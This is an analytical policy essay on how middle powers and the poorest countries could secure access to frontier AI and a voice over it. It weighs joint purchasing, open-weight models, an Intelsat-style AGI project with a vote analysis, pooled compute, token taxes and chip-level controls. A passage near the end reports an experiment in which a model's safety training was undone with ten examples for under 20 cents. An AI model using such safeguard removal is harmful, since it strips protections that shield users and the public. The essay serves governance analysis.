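Smaller markets can buy together. Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit to purchasing AI for hospitals, power grids and railways from one another's companies, to guarantee those companies an income. They could also buy chips jointly and keep a reserve. But they are far behind in spending. The EU hopes to put €30 billion of public and private money into up to seven very large computing centres. That is about 5% of what five American companies may spend in 2026 alone. Brookings also complains that EU members compete over who will host and pay for such projects.

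The US government may object to joint efforts even if they have nothing to do with China. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signers of the American AI Opportunity Statement. According to the draft, signing the Pax Silica Declaration was incompatible with belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter. Brookings points out that this wording could cover a group of only middle powers, so the draft may discourage some governments from joining one even if the department never sends it.

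### Open-weight models as a second supplier

Open-weight models are the alternative that most countries can use in practice. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. He based this on general benchmark scores. The gap is wider in some fields. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the field where governments have worried most about access.

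A three-month delay matters little for ordinary work, and many African developers care more about cost. In Uganda, Ernest Mwebaze compared American and Chinese models for Sunflower, a system that gives farmers weather forecasts and advice in local languages. China's Science and Technology Daily, relaying a New York Times report, says that Alibaba's Qwen handled Uganda's languages better than the Meta and Google models he tried, and cost less. A Kenyan entrepreneur adapted a Chinese model to search about a million legal documents for around $25,000. He estimated that a commercial American model such as Claude could have cost more than $1 million.

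These are individual successes, and the Kenyan comparison is the developer's own. Broader figures are consistent with them but don't measure Africa separately. Chinese open models account for about half of the AI use on OpenRouter, a service that offers more than 400 models, up from less than a quarter a year earlier. Global Times' *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (2026) cites 3 billion downloads of Qwen in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because one company's servers may download the same model many times.

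Developers who use Chinese models may also use American ones. According to Munga's *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026), Sunflower's developer used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models need less computing power and can run on phones, and developers can train them on speech as well as text, which helps users who cannot read. In the bargaining model, having both Qwen and Gemma gives Uganda a better fallback than having either one alone.

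The fallback is much weaker for chips. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series as K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2,800 gigabytes, the entire memory of 35 Nvidia H100s. At $25,000 a chip, it would cost $875,000 just to hold the model in memory. A developer can compress the model to half that size or choose a smaller one. The Kenyan legal system, at about 140 gigabytes, would fit into the memory of two H100s. But a country that wants to run the strongest open model for millions of people needs many more chips, and these still come mainly from American designers and Taiwanese factories.

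Access to future models is also uncertain. Alibaba cannot take back downloaded copies of Qwen, but it could stop publishing new versions, or Beijing could order it to. A country would then be left with a model that fell further behind each month. Lawrence Nderu, a Kenyan computer scientist quoted in The Standard's *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models*, recommends using the current models as "scaffolding" to train local researchers and build African datasets, which would remain useful if new versions stopped. He also warns governments to check how such systems protect data.

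### Conflicting advice for middle powers

Research groups disagree about how much AI middle powers should build for themselves. In *The Race Worth Winning*, a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment and the Foundation for American Innovation, Leicht and Ball (2026) urge these countries to stop waiting for a "sovereign solution". They think middle powers should concentrate on using imported frontier AI well in government and business, and on contracts and technical arrangements that guarantee continued access. They also advise each country to find a role in the AI economy that others depend on, partly to protect its tax revenue.

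Brookings accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China in every part of AI, but it puts less trust in access to foreign systems. It recommends that middle powers train some models jointly and focus on robots and industrial systems, where American companies are less dominant. Europe, Japan and South Korea have valuable factory data and could serve customers who would not trust a Chinese supplier. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is building models of this kind. But it plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so an American export control could still interrupt the project.

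Chatham House sets out four possible strategies and does not rank them:

- **Specialise:** control one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands does through ASML.
- **Align:** commit to one superpower in return for better access, as the UAE has done.
- **Share:** pool money and negotiate as a group, as EU members do.
- **Hedge:** combine suppliers and keep the ability to switch, as Japan tries to do.

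The sharpest disagreement is over whether states should use their positions in the supply chain to bargain. Chatham House advises countries to trade specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. Brookings says Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their supply-chain positions as "instruments of pressure", because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the Netherlands could make access part of a contract for future cooperation without threatening an embargo. In the bargaining model, such an offer avoids the risk of retaliation.

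Chatham House and Brookings also differ over alignment. Chatham House considers it a rational choice for a country with an acute security threat or limited technical capacity, provided that the country negotiates the terms and keeps a way out. Brookings fears that dependence will turn into subordination. In June 2026, even America's closest allies lost access to two models in one evening, which supports Brookings's view. It also raises doubts about Leicht and Ball's plan, because a contract with Anthropic would not have overridden a government order. Access would be more secure if the US government were a party to the agreement.

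Forethought, a research group, urges middle powers to demand the same commercial terms as American companies while they still have economic and military weight. It then wants them to use that weight to ensure that any future superintelligent system would refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. They would need a way to check how another country's AI behaves, which is much harder than checking a delivery of chips.

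### Have outsiders changed any decisions?

The clearest bargaining success is the UAE's chip deal, which let it import computing power above the 2025 country cap. American companies also gained a customer, so the US government had its own reason to agree, in addition to Emirati leverage.

Protest has a weaker record of success. European governments objected to the country caps, but a new president and American chip companies also wanted to end them. Allied leaders asked for access to Anthropic's models at the G7 summit in June 2026, but the first exemption covered only American organisations, so the allies' pressure was probably not decisive. The Commerce Department more likely lifted the remaining controls because of Anthropic's new security measures.

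Britain did better in the autumn, when the White House dropped its request that American companies withhold new models from the AI Security Institute. American developers use the institute's skills to test their models, so Washington had a practical reason to drop the request. Private protests by British officials may also have helped. Successful diplomacy often leaves no public record, so protest looks less useful than it is.

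### What the poorest states can do

Most of this advice is of little use to Malawi or Chad. Leicht and Ball define middle powers as countries with working institutions and industries but no frontier AI of their own, and they treat the least developed countries separately. A government without reliable electricity cannot easily spread its risk across cloud suppliers, and it has no company like ASML to give it bargaining power.

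The poorest states have votes, and have most influence when they vote together. The Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, has repeatedly called in the General Assembly for their fair inclusion in AI governance. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, says in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that they may come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data. Votes helped such countries recover satellite positions at the ITU, where the majority controlled the register, but no UN body controls a register of chips.

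A few poor countries can also speak directly to suppliers. Togo and Rwanda sit with the chief executives of Nvidia and Amazon on the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU helped to launch in July. According to Tanner and colleagues, the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. It might persuade a company to fund a project, but the company would decide which country got it.

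For many of these countries, using AI is a more realistic goal in the next few years than controlling it. Ugandan farmers can get advice from Sunflower even though Uganda has no say over Qwen or Gemma. Kenya can go further because the United States and China are both interested in it. John Tanui, a senior official in Kenya's digital ministry, says African countries want to use American and Chinese technology together, and the Kenyan government already uses a data centre that Huawei built with a Chinese loan. A developer in South Sudan can download the same models as one in Nairobi, but US chip rules put South Sudan in the same arms-embargo group as China, and the South Sudanese government has little to offer in exchange for an exemption.

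## How could access be shared with the affected parties taking part?

Most proposals for sharing AI more widely would give countries outside the leading group benefits but no votes. The proposal with the most detailed voting rules, an international project modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, reserves 10% of its shares for countries that may not have invested anything. Those shares could rarely change a decision under the proposed rules, but small amendments would give them more influence.

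### Benefits without votes

Specialists call efforts to spread the gains from AI across borders "benefit sharing". Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide the options into three categories:

- resources for developing AI, such as chips, data, skilled staff and training methods;
- access to finished systems, through apps, APIs or downloadable models;
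- money, such as part of AI companies' profits or of tax revenue.

A country could receive all three without having any say in the terms. Dennis and colleagues treat representation as a separate matter and recommend that low- and middle-income countries take part in decisions about AI governance. One reason is that a powerful state can use benefits to pressure recipients, for example by threatening to end a country's free computing power unless it supports a UN resolution. They also note that benefit sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI quickly anyway. That may be true of use, but a company can sell Kenya a subscription without giving it a part in deciding who may subscribe.

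| Proposal | What outsiders could get | Who decides | Main safeguard against misuse | Why leading states might agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute coalition of democracies | Data centres and easier chip imports, for partners | Governments, by negotiation | Common security standards | They need partners' electricity, land and money |
| Allied project with licensed chips | Advanced chips, for states that regulate AI | The US leads, with allies | Inspections, and no chips for states that fail them | Assurance that nobody is training dangerous models in secret |
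| Project modelled on Intelsat | Use of models and a share of profits | Shareholders, with 52% for the US | One project controls frontier training | The US shares the cost and keeps most of the control |
| Pooled buying | Computing power | The fund's members | Checks on each user | Their companies gain customers |
| Tax on AI use | Tax revenue | Each country's own government | None of its own | Little reason, unless many countries act together |
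| Open weights with controlled chips | Models to download and chips to run them | A group of states | Limits built into the chips | They could sell chips more widely |

### Building with allies

In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) propose that democracies build computing power together through a loose network without a formal organisation. Its members could speed up reviews of each other's investments, study safety jointly and agree on rules for reporting incidents. US export rules could also favour members, as the AI Diffusion Rule favoured 18 partners, but this time Washington might negotiate the terms with its allies.

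The paper appeals to American interests by arguing that the United States cannot build enough data centres alone. Its electricity grid is under strain, many residents oppose new sites, and other countries' privacy laws require companies to do some computing locally. The Gulf states build quickly, but Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026.

A country can gain influence in this network by building fast. In the paper's financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Getting such a project from approval to running chips takes about 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. If Germany could halve its time to 21 months, its speed would be valuable to the network.

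But this is bargaining power, and a country with little electricity or money would have hardly any. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept this, writing that democracies that do not rise to the challenge "will have little say in the matter". A loose network would also have no procedure to stop Washington from cutting off a partner. The partners' main protection would be the data centres in their own territory. The paper suggests that a group of countries hosting even a single-digit share of the world's computing power could do real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline.

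An older plan offers clearer conditions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines four institutions:

- Each country regulates the largest training runs on its territory.
- An international agency checks that the national rules work, and promotes research and benefit sharing.
- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that meet the agency's standards may import the most advanced chips.
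- The United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models in a joint project.

Chips are both the reward for joining and the means of enforcement. A country that left safety to others would lose its supply, which deals with free riding. Inspectors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip failed to answer in time, it might be busy with an undeclared training run, and inspectors could detect this sign without seeing what the chip was computing.

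In principle, Indonesia could then qualify for chips by passing inspections rather than by offering Washington investment. It would still have no place in the joint project, so its influence would depend on whether it helped to write the agency's standards. Helping to write them would matter even more under a stricter scheme described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), in which certified states must also restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

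Belfield assumes that frontier training will continue to need enormous, visible data centres. He accepts that the case for his plan would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites.

### The Intelsat model

The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat gave the United States control and its allies some influence. Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%.

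At Intelsat, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. For some, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. Such a deadline is a good answer to the worry that shared control would be too slow. Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously anyway, and its satellites covered the globe within five years.

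The United States had the technology to go ahead alone. It chose to work with partners largely because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and needed foreign governments to allow ground stations. Yet it kept developing countries out of the founding talks because it expected them to demand one vote per country.

Those countries gained more influence later because the first agreement was temporary and committed its members to negotiate a permanent one, open to every member of the ITU. From 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40% of the weighted votes, and a new assembly gave each country one vote. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), also endorses the principle that satellite communication should be available to all nations on a "non-discriminatory basis". The United States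 had expected its technical lead to shrink, so it accepted less influence later in exchange for control early on. It may refuse a similar arrangement for AI if it expects its lead to grow.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), presented as work in progress, adapts the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would need the project's approval to train a frontier model outside it.

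Other countries could invest and become members, or they could stay outside "in good standing" by not training frontier models without permission and not attacking members. Countries in good standing would receive:

- cheap but restricted access to the project's models;
- the right to trade in AI products;
- a share of the profits;
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

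Under the draft treaty, members would have the right to buy frontier chips, but a country in good standing might still be unable to import any. Countries that broke the conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States would share the cost of training with its partners. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The United States would also get first access to its allies' chips and chip-making machines. The proposal admits that its small founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that a UN-led project would be less feasible and could stall in the Security Council.

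### What could 10% of the votes do?

The proposal gives the United States 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Later investors can buy 23%, and the last 10% is for countries in good standing. Half of that 10% is divided equally among countries and half by population.

If all 184 UN members outside the founding group were in good standing, had invested nothing and shared the whole 10%, each would get about 0.027% from the half divided equally. Malawi, with about 22 million of the 7.4 billion people in these countries, would get another 0.015% from the half divided by population, or roughly 0.04% in all. India would get about 1% in all. Neither would sit on the project's board, which is for countries that have provided more than 1% of the investment.

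These shares may not carry votes. The proposal ties votes to shares and denies votes only to companies and individuals, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members. If only members can vote, countries that do not invest cannot vote on decisions or block them.

Suppose instead that their 10% does count, and that other countries have bought the 23%. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, need two-thirds. The table shows what happens if each group votes as a bloc, and what would change if that threshold were 70%.

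| Who votes in favour | Share of votes | Passes at two-thirds? | Passes at 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | No | No |
| United States and non-investing countries | 62% | No | No |
| United States and other founders | 67% | Yes | No |
| United States and later investors | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| United States, other founders and non-investing countries | 77% | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | No | No |

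If proposals need two-thirds of the vote, the non-investing countries' 10% can change the result only when the other founders or the later investors split. When each group votes together, an American proposal passes without the non-investing countries if either group supports it, and fails even with their votes if both oppose it. But if the later investors and some founders holding 7% vote against, the proposal has 60% and needs the non-investing countries' votes to pass.

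Together, the later investors and the non-investing countries have 33%, just short of the third they need to block a major decision. They could block one if a founder with 1% joined them. The proposal's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, which would let any four of the nine block one. The draft treaty omits this condition, and neither version gives the later investors or the non-investing countries a similar power.

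Raising the threshold to 70% would help the non-investing countries a good deal. The United States and the other founders would then need support from either the later investors or the poorest countries. That would give countries like Malawi some bargaining power, though still not a veto.

Non-investing countries would need a veto most when their own rights were at stake. Deciding that a country is no longer in good standing and amending the treaty are both major decisions, so the founders could promise the world 10% and later take it back with their own 67%. One remedy would be to require a separate majority of the non-investing countries for a short list of decisions, such as reducing their 10% or permanently removing a country's standing. If a country stole a model, the project could still suspend that country at once for a few months, so that friendly governments could not protect it.

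A short list would also keep the project fast. Forethought wants to limit other countries' influence to a few decisions for the same reason, and because the United States is more likely to accept that.

The treaty would also have to specify whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all shares or only of voting shares. Companies may buy some of the 23%, but their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%. It could then take every major decision alone unless the founders' separate approval were also required.

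Votes give countries little influence if the country with the data centres can ignore them. Forethought therefore suggests placing half of the project's computing power outside the United States and installing kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. If technically possible, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the finished model, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the model. These measures would protect the founders from the United States, but to protect anyone else, the project would also have to give switches or encrypted parts to countries outside the founding group.

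### Pooled buying and public compute

Countries that cannot join a superpower's project could buy computing power together. Fabro Steibel, who directs the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, calls his version "Gavi for AI", after the vaccine alliance. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), a record of a panel he moderated, describes three working groups. One would raise and account for the money, one would decide what to buy, and one would decide how to distribute it. If recipient countries had half the seats in the third group, they would have a formal say over their own access without needing a vote on American export rules.

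A Canadian official on the panel, Alisson O'Beirne, argued that countries negotiate better as a group. But OpenAI's Ivy Lau-Schindewolf pointed out that everyone needs more computing power, and a buyers' club does not increase the supply of chips. The club would have to sign contracts early to avoid ending up at the back of the queue, as COVAX did with vaccines.

It would also need far more money. Canada and Britain have committed $10 million to an "equal compute network". That would buy 400 H100 chips at $25,000 each, with nothing left for electricity or staff.

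*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines a larger body, a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would use money from member states and development programmes to buy or develop AI systems for people whom companies serve badly. Any such fund invites free riding, since each government would like the others to pay. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) looks for answers in Elinor Ostrom's studies of how farmers and fishers successfully manage shared water and fishing grounds. She found that in the arrangements that lasted, members contributed in line with what they took out, and most people affected by the rules could help change them.

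Charging poor countries the full cost of what they use would defeat the purpose of the fund. They could contribute in other ways, for example by providing electricity, translators or local test data. Ostrom's second finding supports giving seats to the people who use the computing power as well as to the governments that pay for it.

The fund could also make it harder for elites to capture the benefits by accepting applications directly from hospitals, universities and start-ups, and publishing what each receives. A minister who controlled the country's allotment might give it to a relative's company or to the secret police. If the fund rented out computing power remotely, it could close the account of anyone who misused it. Some governments would resent being bypassed. Users would depend on the fund's judgement, so they would need a way to appeal.

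The UN could also run the fund. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report drafted mainly at Chinese institutions, recommends a UN-centred system for governing AI and mentions a report by the Secretary-General on voluntary financing. Every member state could then vote on the fund's rules, but donors who disliked the result could stop paying.

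### A tax on AI use

Taxes are a steadier source of money than donations. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to study "token taxes", which add a percentage to the price of using a model. If the tax is 10% and a customer's use costs $1, the AI company owes 10 cents. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers by companies above a certain revenue. The country where the customer lives would collect it, even if the model runs abroad. This is the only one of the six proposals that an excluded country's government could adopt by itself.

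The poorest countries would collect the least, however, because their people spend the least on AI. They would do better if countries shared part of the revenue. Suppose each country below taxes AI use at 10% and puts a fifth of the revenue into a common fund, which is shared out in proportion to population. The spending figures are invented.

| | Spending on AI | Tax collected | Revenue after sharing |
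|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (84 million people) | $2 billion | $200 million | $182 million |
| Kenya (56 million) | $100 million | $10 million | $23 million |
| Malawi (22 million) | $5 million | $0.5 million | $6 million |

Malawi would have about 12 times as much revenue, and Germany would give up 9% of its own. Germany might accept that loss to gain allies against the United States, which has threatened tariffs on countries that tax digital services. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition could resist such threats better than a single country, and note that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

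Collecting the tax would be difficult, because a company can under-report how much its customers use. The paper suggests that cloud providers check the reported figures against their own records, that tax authorities charge a standard rate if this fails, and that auditors look inside the system as a last resort. Only the audits would work today. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own chips would escape the tax. Companies might also pass the cost on to customers, and some people in poor countries could then no longer afford the service.

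Irwin and colleagues also worry that governments funded by taxes on AI, as some are now funded by oil, would have less reason to care what their citizens want. A government could reduce this risk by paying part of the revenue directly to its citizens. Dennis and colleagues list cash transfers among the options for sharing AI's financial proceeds.

### Open weights with controls in the chips

Open-weight models already give outsiders the most secure kind of access, because their makers cannot withdraw it, even from dangerous users. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They also did this to a closed model, through its maker's own customisation service, so keeping weights secret does not solve the problem by itself.

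Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, would leave models open and put the controls in the chips. Each new AI chip would contain a tamper-proof module that checks whether its owner is following certain rules. He proposes three to begin with:

- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models run only on registered machines that prevent unauthorised copying.
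- Chips report regularly that they comply, and lose some of their capability if they miss a report.

The second rule is hard to apply to open-weight models, since anyone can copy them. It would make more sense for closed models, or for strong models that a government shares with selected countries.

Chips already in use would mostly escape the system. This may be acceptable for preventing the secret training of large new models, which takes huge numbers of chips, because the old chips will soon be a small part of the world's total. The controls would do less to stop criminals from misusing finished models, since a few dozen old H100s can hold even a very large one.

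The leading states might agree because controlled chips would be safer to export, so their companies could sell to countries that now face restrictions. Recipients would have more say than under an export licence. Gomes wants regional bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN (the association of South-East Asian states) or Mercosur (a South American trade bloc) to check compliance and settle disputes. The technology could also let a group of states set the rules jointly, with no single government in charge.

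If chips lose capability without regular approval, recipients would need to know who can withhold it. Suppose ten states supervise the system and eight must agree to any decision. If a country's chips need a new approval every year, any three of the ten can shut them down by refusing. Under a different rule, the chips would keep working unless eight states voted to restrict them, so any three could block a restriction. This second rule gives a recipient such as Malawi much more security, but it would also let three friendly governments protect a country that was misusing its chips.
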